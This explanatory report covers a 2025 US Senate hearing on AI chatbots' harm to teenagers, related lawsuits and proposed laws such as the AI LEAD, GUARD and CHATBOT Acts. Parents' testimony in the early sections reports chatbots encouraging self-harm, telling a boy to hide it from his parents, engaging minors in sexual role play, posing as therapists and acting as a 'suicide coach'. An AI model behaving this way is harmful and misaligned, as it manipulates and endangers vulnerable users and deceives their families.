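# The 2025 Senate Hearing on AI Chatbots and the Comparison with Social Media's Harms to Teenagers

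## What happened at the hearing, and how did senators bring social media into it?

On 16 September 2025, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the harm that AI chatbots may do to children and teenagers. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Dick Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Three parents testified, all of whom blamed a chatbot for what had happened to their sons. Two had each lost a teenage son to suicide, and the third had a son in residential treatment after he harmed himself. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it the first major hearing by US lawmakers on chatbot safety.

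Social media came up in both the opening and closing statements. Senators and witnesses argued that Congress had failed to protect children from social media companies and was about to make the same mistake with AI chatbots. Two bills followed that autumn, the AI LEAD Act on lawsuits against AI companies and the GUARD Act on minors' access to companion chatbots.

### The products and the legal terms

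A companion chatbot, or AI companion, is a chatbot that simulates a friend, partner or confidant, either because its maker designed it to or because people use it that way. The main example is Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies where users talk with characters, some modelled on celebrities. A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is one that a company sells for many tasks. The two kinds overlap. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, counted ChatGPT as a companion whenever someone uses it for emotional or mental health support (Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*).

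Section 230 is a 1996 US law that protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a stranger posts something harmful about you on Facebook, you can usually sue the stranger but not Facebook. A chatbot generates its own replies, so lawyers dispute whether the law protects the company behind it.

Product liability law lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product. One ground for suing is a design defect, which is a fault in the product's design rather than a manufacturing error in one unit or something a user posted. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

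### The testimony

The first parent, a mother from East Texas, testified as Jane Doe. She had sued Character Technologies and Google anonymously the year before and had never spoken publicly about the case. Her testimony is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). She said that her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months he had panic attacks, withdrew from his family, stopped eating and began to harm himself. By her account, the chatbot encouraged the self-harm, blamed his parents for it, told him to hide it from them, and called killing them an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She told Hawley that her son had never harmed himself before a character on the app described doing it. She also said that the company had pushed her lawsuit into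 arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100.

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died in 2024 at 14. Her wrongful death suit names Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She testified that chatbots on Character.AI engaged her son in sexual role play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, no chatbot told him it was a machine or that he should talk to a person. She had not been allowed to read his last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

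Matthew Raine's son Adam died in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine said the chatbot began as a homework helper and became a "suicide coach". By his count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. He said it also discouraged Adam from letting his family find out what he was planning. Raine accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat competitors.

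Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT referred Adam to a crisis line. *Their teenage sons died by suicide. Now they are sounding an alarm*, an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio, took Raine's testimony to mean that it never did. But Raine (2025) says in *Written Testimony* that ChatGPT showed hotline information in a cursory way and then continued the conversation. The family's complaint is therefore that a safeguard existed but did not interrupt the conversation.

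The parents wanted somewhat different things. Doe asked for a children's online safety law, safety testing and outside certification before release, and families' right to go to court. Garcia wanted age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o. He doubted that protections for minors would be enough, since he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either.

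Torney drew on his organisation's surveys and safety tests to argue that these families were not isolated cases. He put four requests to Congress:

- require companies to check users' ages and limit companion chatbots for anyone under 18
- set up liability for companies whose AI systems harm children
- mandate safety testing and public reporting of failures
- leave the states free to pass their own AI laws

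The last of these was about preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Some senators had recently proposed stopping states from regulating AI. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether anyone on the panel thought that was a good idea, and nobody did.

Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, had the longest list of requests. In *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein* (2025), he asked Congress to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to make them disclose persistently that they are not human. He also wanted independent testing before release, protective default settings for young people, AI literacy lessons, funding for long-term research, and a privacy law that forbids the sale of minors' data. The two experts differed on whether to ban companion chatbots for minors, which Prinstein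 did not request, but neither mentioned the difference.

No company testified. Hawley said he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to come or send someone, and had invited other executives too. Zuckerberg declined, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, twice read out her office telephone number for the companies to call and raised the possibility of a subpoena.

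No witness argued against regulation. The parents testified under oath, but two of them had pending lawsuits over the events they described, and nobody in the room had reason to test their accounts. Doe was in a dispute with the company Garcia had sued. No one at the hearing answered the claims about what the companies knew and intended.

### What "the same mistake" meant

"We must not repeat social media" sounds like one argument. At the hearing it was at least five, and they need different evidence.

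Hawley compared the companies' business models. The week before, two whistleblowers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had testified to senators. Hawley said their evidence showed that Meta's goal on all its platforms was engagement, meaning how long and how often people use a product, because engagement leads to profit. He believed that chatbot companies had the same goal and that sexual content was one way to keep teenagers engaged. Torney agreed that this design was deliberate. In his later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) compared a chatbot's constant approval to the "like" button on social media, but described it as more personal and "potentially more potent". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, described a business in which having more children online brings in more advertisers. That description fits Meta better than it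 fits the Raine case, because Adam used a paid version of ChatGPT, according to Torney, and an extra hour of use by a subscriber does not bring in advertising money.

Hawley also argued that technology firms' record on social media was a reason not to trust them with AI, saying sarcastically that they had done "such a great job" with it. He said the whistleblowers had shown that Meta suppressed studies finding harm to children, and he displayed the company's leaked internal guidelines for chatbots. As he read them out, they called it acceptable to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness. Torney likewise accused Meta of a long pattern of hiding internal research on young users' mental health.

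If Hawley read the guidelines correctly, they are strong evidence about Meta and directly concern chatbots. But none of the three families had sued Meta. Hawley acknowledged to Garcia and Doe that theirs was a different company but said the policy was the same. Garcia agreed. Doe did not answer, though both mothers had confirmed shortly before that chatbots pushed sexually explicit content to their sons. Nobody quoted a comparable document from Character Technologies or OpenAI, so the charge that those two companies had a known, written policy relied on an analogy with Meta.

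Prinstein said most plainly that Congress had been late to act on social media. He had testified about it to the full Judiciary Committee in 2023, and he said that in the two years since, many other countries had passed rules while the federal government did little. "We did not act decisively on social media as it emerged," he told the senators, and he said children were suffering as a result. He wanted action on chatbots without waiting for long-term studies, arguing that decades of research on adolescent development already point to the risks. His claim about timing holds only if the harm from social media is real and an earlier law would have reduced it, and the witnesses assumed both.

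The failure senators had in mind was Congress's failure to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blumenthal and Blackburn had led work on for three years. The bill would place a duty of care on online platforms, which Blumenthal said should cover algorithms that drive bullying, eating disorders and suicide among children. He noted that the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in the previous Congress. The House never passed it, and nobody was at the hearing to give the House's reasons. Blumenthal said "Big Tech blocked it", and Klobuchar said that AI bills more generally stall because bigger interests prevail.

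By September 2025 KOSA was before the Senate again. Blumenthal suggested either adding chatbot provisions to it or dealing with chatbots in a separate bill. Durbin was pleased to agree with Hawley, and recalled that the Judiciary Committee had voted unanimously to act on children's online safety when he chaired it. That agreement was less reassuring than it looked, because nearly the whole Senate had also supported KOSA and it still had not become law.

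Blumenthal said technology companies tell parents that better parenting would have prevented the harm. He compared this to selling a car with faulty brakes and then blaming the driver for hitting a tree. In his view, a chatbot is a product like a toaster or a car, and the companies call it a service only to escape product liability.

Jane Doe's testimony was his best support. She and her husband had used screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media account. He had avoided the danger that everyone warned about but encountered another in a chatbot. Raine's story supported the same point. When Raine and his wife searched Adam's phone after his death, they were looking for trouble on social media or bullying in text messages. They thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, and OpenAI did not sell it as a companion.

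Prinstein told Klobuchar that the problem lay in the functions of these products, not their content. On social media, he pointed to likes, notifications and beauty filters, and on chatbots, to the programming that keeps children talking and persuades them they have a human friend. Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech mostly cover content, so a legal complaint about design is more likely to overcome them.

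Prinstein also argued that chatbots are worse than social media, for two reasons. First, teenagers nearly always know when they are on social media, but people often don't know that they are dealing with AI, and some chatbots pretend to be human. His written testimony gives the example of a chatbot that breaks off a conversation, saying that its parents are calling it to dinner. Second, most parents use social media themselves, so they have some idea of what their children see there, but few have any experience with companion chatbots.

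The second reason fits all three families. Garcia said that doctors had not heard of these apps either, and Doe recalled that when she took her son to a psychologist, the response was that a chatbot "isn't real". The first reason fits less well, because ChatGPT is openly an AI product and nothing in Raine's testimony suggests that Adam took it for a person. Raine described a boy who confided in a machine because it was always there and always approved of him. A label saying "this is an AI" might do little to prevent that kind of attachment.

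This claim is also in tension with the others. If chatbots differ from social media in such important ways, rules written for social media may miss what makes chatbots dangerous.

### Tobacco, cars and toys

Social media was the warning. For examples of what to do, the speakers mostly went elsewhere.

Durbin recalled his campaign against the tobacco industry. He said that 25 per cent of schoolchildren used tobacco when he began, and fewer than 5 per cent do now. He concluded that companies change when their conduct costs them money, and announced that he was working on the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court. Garcia cited tobacco, cars without seat belts and unsafe toys as cases in which Congress had acted against an industry that put profit before safety. Doe also cited seat belts, arguing that safety rules need not stop innovation. Blackburn listed things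 the law already keeps from children in the physical world, including alcohol, firearms and strip clubs.

Torney later added drugs, which need approval from a federal regulator before sale, along with crash tests for cars and government inspection of food.

These precedents are arguments for different laws. Durbin's tobacco comparison supports letting victims sue after they are harmed. Drug approval and crash tests support requiring outside checks before a product is released, and Blackburn's list supports age limits. Hawley said companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury", so he wanted Congress to start by opening the courts to victims.

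### What the companies said outside the room

On the morning of the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive published a post, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, on how the company weighs these three principles when they conflict. Altman (2025) wrote that for teenagers, safety would come ahead of privacy and freedom. OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. If unsure, it would apply the under-18 version, and in some places it might ask for identification. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even for a piece of fiction. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

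Much of this matched what the witnesses asked for a few hours later, but all of it was a promise about future products. Hawley held up the post and said that the companies could not be trusted. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called "a big, splashy announcement right on the eve of a hearing" a common tactic that Meta uses "all the time" (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach,’ parents testify*). OpenAI did follow up quickly on part of the announcement, previewing controls on 29 September that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' (J, 2025, *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*).

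Character Technologies expressed sympathy to the families. It also said it had given senators the information they requested earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025). A spokesperson told NPR the company had put substantial resources into safety over the past year. It now had a separate version for under-18s, a feature that gives parents some insight into their children's use, and a notice in every chat that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction.

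Meta declined to comment to Axios but told NPR that it was changing its chatbots to make them safer for teenagers. In the spring, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots held sexual conversations with minors, an unnamed spokesman had dismissed the use described as so manufactured that it was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Blackburn read that reply aloud at the hearing. Two days later, Hawley sent letters demanding documents on chatbot policies.

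## Can families sue over chatbot harm, and what would the AI LEAD Act change?

Families can already sue, and several have settled with the company behind Character.AI. But courts have not resolved whether a chatbot legally counts as a product or whether its replies are protected speech. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, but judges would still have to decide the speech question.

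### How plaintiffs got around Section 230

Section 230 blocked most suits against social media companies because the posts that hurt teenagers usually come from other users. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore attacked the platforms' design, which is the companies' own work. In Los Angeles, they focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

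The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman, named in court as KGM, who said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. During the trial, defence lawyers repeatedly objected that questions about design were straying into content. The distinction between design and content matters even more for chatbots. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube, which Google owns, was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the judge refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube appealed about a week later (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

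The state of New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection law and won a jury verdict one day before the Los Angeles verdict. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were and had exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental harm, and it set a penalty of $375 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August a judge added $567 million and told Meta to take measures to protect its youngest users (Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). Meta has said it will appeal the verdict. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to claims that a company misled people about safety, because the company's own assurances are not content supplied by others.

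A second Los Angeles trial never got past jury selection. Meta settled with a plaintiff on 30 October (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled with two on 2 November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

The largest sum by far also came from a settlement. In August, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that $12 billion is guaranteed and the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and claims by individuals and school districts continue.

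### Whose words are they?

Section 230 applies only where *another* content provider supplied the information. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it. When ChatGPT replies, OpenAI's own system writes the sentences, so it is hard to say that someone else supplied them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, when he said that AI that generates text goes beyond selecting or sorting other people's content.

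The companies can argue that other people help create a chatbot's replies, since the model learns from text that others wrote and users steer it with their prompts. On Character.AI, users also write the descriptions that shape many of the characters. OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences against the Raine family, but Character Technologies did not rely on it when it asked a court to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit.

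It also argued that Character.AI is a service, while product liability law covers only products, and that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output and users' right to receive it. Both arguments have respectable precedents. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for readers who were poisoned after relying on errors in its mushroom encyclopedia, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product.

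On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

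The ruling was a limited victory for Garcia. Conway was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and she left the free speech question for later. Her distinction between the app and the ideas in it is also hard to apply. Missing age checks are plainly a matter of design, but a character that encourages self-harm does so in words, and a defence lawyer will call that content, as Meta's lawyers did in Los Angeles.

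In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they did not disclose, before any higher court had reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow that reasoning but don't have to.

The free speech question has since come up in another Florida case. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, she replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company from the suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

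### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam towards help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The case appears to be undecided.

It is now one of many such cases. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that also represents the Raines, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts before October 2026, and the courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four more on 14 October. One of the four is about the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

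Other state attorneys general have followed New Mexico's approach. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and a federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share counsel and long passages of text.

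The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite its 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of the alleged deception. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix point out that these allegations closely follow the case against Meta, including the claim that flattery and imitated emotion are meant to raise engagement and make users dependent.

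A state that sues over deception has to show that the company misled consumers, but it does not usually have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. That makes these suits easier to win than the Raines' in one important respect. However, penalties generally go to the state and would not compensate a family for what happened to its child.

### What the AI LEAD Act would do

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, S. 2937) on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after the hearing. The bill classifies every AI system as a product, so companies facing claims under the Act could no longer argue that their AI is a service.

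The bill's definition of an AI system covers any software that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions using machine learning, statistics or other computational methods. On its face, that includes the system that ranks posts on Instagram as well as ChatGPT. The definition of "design" covers the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a developer could not escape liability simply by saying that it never programmed the chatbot to behave that way.

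A claimant could sue a developer on any of four grounds:

- **Careless design.** The developer failed to take reasonable care. The claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".
- **Failure to warn.** The developer gave inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
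- **Broken promise.** The developer made a specific claim about the product, and the product did not live up to it.
- **Strict liability.** The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused, in a foreseeable way. The developer is liable even if it took all possible care.

Every ground requires proof that the fault was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to it for the law to assign responsibility. Harm includes injury, death and emotional distress.

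The fourth ground, strict liability, could matter most. Only the first ground requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design, so a lawyer who could not do that would plead the fourth instead. The reference to foreseeable misuse would also weaken one of OpenAI's answers to the Raines, since it is surely foreseeable that some teenagers will use a chatbot without their parents' consent.

The bill would let individuals or their legal representatives, groups suing as a class, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. They would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years would not start until they turn 18. A developer normally does not have to warn users of an open and obvious risk, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. The developer could try to rebut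 that presumption.

Companies that license an AI system from a developer and offer it to others would generally not be liable unless they substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it, or the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

The Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. This is close to what Robbie Torney asked for at the hearing. Under this approach, companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, despite the promise of "more predictable legal outcomes" in the bill's findings.

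The bill doesn't mention Section 230. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that backs the bill, said it ensures that AI companies "cannot repeat the mistakes of social media", and named Section 230 as the critical mistake (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). But a company sued under the Act could still raise Section 230 as a defense, and a judge would have to decide how the two laws interact. Courts would also have to decide any free speech challenge, because Congress can't settle that constitutional question by declaring in the bill's findings that it works "without implicating expressive speech".

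As of June 2026, AIP's page on the AI LEAD Act listed four co-sponsors (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) and no action after the bill's introduction. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Jane Doe's case under the bill

Character Technologies tried to move Jane Doe's lawsuit into arbitration, a private process without a jury, by citing terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She could already argue that ordinary contract law usually lets minors back out of their agreements, but she would still have had to dispute the contract before anyone considered what the chatbot did.

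The AI LEAD Act would make terms and conditions unenforceable if they waive any right, rule out any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The $100 cap on liability would be easy to strike down because residential treatment costs far more.

The arbitration clause would probably be unenforceable too, because it keeps cases out of court, but this is less certain than the sponsors may assume. The bill never uses the word "arbitration", and a 1925 federal law requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court sent consumers to arbitration even though the statute they relied on mentioned a right to sue and voided waivers of their rights. Congress explicitly named arbitration agreements when it ended forced arbitration of sexual harassment claims in 2022, and adding the same wording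 to this bill would remove the doubt.

The family would still have time to sue under the Act. A boy who was 15 in 2023 turned 18 in 2025 or 2026 and would have until 2029 or 2030 to bring his own claim. The time limit on his mother's claim would start when she discovered the harm and its cause. The bill covers any action begun after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. It would not cover the suit she filed in 2024, so she would need to file a new one.

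On the merits, Doe could plead all four grounds. The app store's rating for ages 12 and up might count as a promise about the product if she could show that the company was responsible for the rating. The company could not easily argue that the danger was obvious to a 15-year-old. Causation would be the hardest part to prove, and her best evidence is that her son had never harmed himself before a character described doing it.

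This may make no practical difference to Doe, because the January settlements included families in Texas. The bill's rule covers terms and conditions and would not reopen a settlement that both sides reached after a dispute had begun.

### Would more lawsuits make chatbots safer?

Durbin and Hawley, the bill's sponsors, argue that it would give companies an incentive to make their products safe. In their one-page summary of the AI LEAD Act, they stress that the bill prescribes no particular steps for developers. Companies would decide how to make a product safe and would be liable if they got it wrong. Hawley compared this to a parent's right to sue when a defective toy car injures a child.

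The Meta settlement is the best evidence for their view so far. Besides paying money, Meta accepted night-time limits for teenagers, hidden like counts by default and an independent auditor. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". But the evidence is limited. Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal doesn't change infinite scroll, one of the features plaintiffs had attacked from the start. The states began suing in 2023 under existing laws, and it took them almost three years to get the settlement.

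I think whether a new Act is necessary depends on who is suing. Attorneys general seem to manage well with consumer protection law. Families have one favourable ruling from a trial judge, which no appeals court has tested, and they can still end up in arbitration. Families would gain much more from the bill than the states would.

The most obvious objection to the bill is cost. Strict liability applies no matter how careful the developer was, and the bill's definition of an AI system covers small software firms as well as OpenAI. Defending even a weak claim is expensive, and a cautious firm might withdraw a useful product or stop it from discussing mental health. Supporters can reply that makers of cars and toys have long operated under similar rules. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, finds that the bill's provisions on warnings align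 closely with traditional product liability law. The supporters' reply is more convincing for companies selling chatbots to millions of teenagers than for a two-person firm selling forecasting software. A narrower definition of an AI system would address much of the objection.

Retroactivity is harder to defend if the sponsors' purpose is to make companies design safer products, because a law passed in 2027 cannot change how they designed a chatbot in 2023. An analysis in the National Law Review lists it first among the bill's potential shortcomings. Compensation is a better defence, since without this clause the families whose testimony prompted the bill could not use it. Courts generally allow Congress to apply civil laws to past events if it does so explicitly, as this bill does, though punitive damages for past conduct would be more open to challenge.

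Families suing over a suicide must also prove causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of responsibility, with exceptions that vary by state. Suicide also rarely has a single cause. Meta made a similar argument in Los Angeles, saying that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The jury still found against Meta, because it only had to decide whether the company's negligence was a substantial factor. However, KGM was alive to testify about what had happened to her, and families in suicide cases have no such testimony from the victim.

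The AI LEAD Act does little to help families prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. It lets a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, but only when the incident is of a kind that product defects ordinarily cause, and suicide is not. Families suing over chatbots have one advantage over those suing over social media, because the conversations usually survive. A jury can read what the chatbot wrote and when, while reconstructing what a feed showed a teenager two years ago is much harder. But even a complete transcript can't show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot, and a family would still have to persuade a jury on that point under the Act.

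## Should minors be kept off companion chatbots, and can their age be checked?

Lawsuits come after a child has been hurt. The GUARD Act would intervene earlier by barring everyone under 18 from companion chatbots and requiring companies to check users' ages. Its definition of a companion fits Character.AI well but ChatGPT poorly. Current age checks let some teenagers through, and stricter ones require adults to give up more privacy. A rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, would instead let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's permission. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

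### What the GUARD Act would require

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062) on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing, and 19 senators from both parties co-sponsored it. The Judiciary Committee approved an amended version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves were in the room, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

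News reports disagree about the size of the fines because the official document contains two versions of the bill. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) first shows the original text, struck out, with fines of up to $100,000. The committee's replacement, which is now the current version of the bill, follows it and sets the maximum at $250,000.

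Under the replacement, an AI companion is a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user and also meets at least one of two tests:

- **Affection or disclosure.** It persistently responds in ways that suggest affection or attachment to the user, or it engages in interactions involving the user's emotional disclosures.
- **Persona.** It presents a persistent identity, persona or character, and holds itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

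The new definition depends on how the chatbot behaves, whereas the original depended on whether the company had designed it to encourage companionship. A company therefore could not avoid the new definition by showing that it never meant to build a companion.

Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account when the Act took effect, 180 days after enactment, and reopen each one only once the user proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove this when they signed up, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically. The Act makes no exception for minors whose parents consent.

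This is age verification, which requires proof of age. It is the strictest kind of age assurance, a term that covers any way of establishing a user's age, including guessing it from behaviour. The bill does not accept a typed-in birth date alone. It accepts government identification, or a bank, app store or device account that rests on such identification. It also allows any other "commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether someone is an adult, so courts and regulators would have to decide much of what qualifies.

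The disclosure rules apply to general-purpose chatbots too. A chatbot would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and could never claim to be human or a licensed professional. It would also have to remind users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The original bill required a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. The committee dropped that requirement, although Mitch Prinstein had asked at the hearing for persistent disclosure.

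Each violation of these rules could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000. The bill also creates two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. One is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The other covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to kill or injure themselves or to commit violence. The second offence originally covered chatbots that merely encouraged or promoted suicide, and it protected adults as well.

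The US Attorney General could sue for civil penalties, but state attorneys general could only ask a court to stop a violation. Families would get no right to sue unless Congress also passed the AI LEAD Act.

### Would it have reached the three families?

Character.AI almost certainly meets the persona test, because its users talk to lasting characters. The company's notice in every chat that the character is fictional would not exempt it, since the definition covers a "fictional character." Characters that play romantic partners would also meet the affection test. Character.AI could avoid coverage only through the definition's opening condition, which requires a simulated relationship. A character that only drills Spanish verbs does not simulate one, but the bill does not make clear whether the "chatbot" is that character or the whole app.

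ChatGPT has a name and a fairly steady manner, but it does not normally present itself as sentient or fictional, and the bill does not define "social entity". Whether it counts as an AI companion therefore depends on the bill's wording about emotional disclosures. Under that wording, ChatGPT was plausibly an AI companion when Adam Raine confided in it for months and it kept answering, but not when he used it for homework.

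The table applies each rule as if it had been in force at the time and takes the parents' accounts as true.

| Rule | Jane Doe's son | Sewell Setzer III | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for under-18s | Covered | Covered | Covered only if his disclosures made ChatGPT a companion |
| Disclosure that it is AI | Covered, with doubtful effect | Covered; his mother said no chatbot told him it was a machine | Covered, but nothing suggests he thought it was human |
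| No posing as a licensed professional | Not at issue | Covered; chatbots posed as psychotherapists | Not at issue |
| Sexual content offence | Probably | Probably | Not at issue |
| Suicide and self-harm offence | Probably, since his mother said the chatbot encouraged self-harm | Unclear from the testimony | Possibly, if a "suicide coach" induces |

The two offences would also require proof that the company knew about the problem or recklessly ignored it. So the bill would have protected Adam mainly through its ban, which depends on a phrase under which the same product is a companion for one user and a study aid for another.

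OpenAI would have to address this before a conversation began, either by verifying every user's age, including those who only want help with a spreadsheet, or by training ChatGPT to avoid emotional conversations with anyone it had not verified. The second option would let teenagers keep using ChatGPT for homework, but it might also lead ChatGPT to dismiss a distressed 16-year-old. Giving someone a crisis line number probably does not simulate a relationship, so the bill should not forbid it, but a company facing penalties of $250,000 per violation may not want to do much more.

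### Leaving it to parents

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) two days before the GUARD Act vote. They say their bill puts "parents, not Big Tech, in charge" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*).

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026) would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. For a teenager, the company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent, and the parent could choose whether to set up a family account. A family account would let the parent limit the time spent, turn off notifications and rewards, and read the full record of conversations. Settings would default to the most protective option.

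The committee later amended the bill. Cruz says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that it now also requires companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and tell the parents if the minor is on a family account.

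This might have helped the Raines more than the GUARD Act would. They thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and would presumably have agreed to let their son use it, but they could have learned from an alert or the transcripts that he was using it for more than studying. But the alert depends on a family account, and parents who see nothing to worry about are the least likely to set one up. Jane Doe's parental controls didn't show her what the chatbot was telling her son. The bill would have let her see it, if she had known that he was on the app.

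The CHATBOT Act as introduced does not require age verification. Its duties apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, or when the circumstances make it obvious. The bill covers only services whose primary function is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. Meta, whose guidelines Hawley had displayed, could argue that this definition excludes a chatbot inside Instagram.

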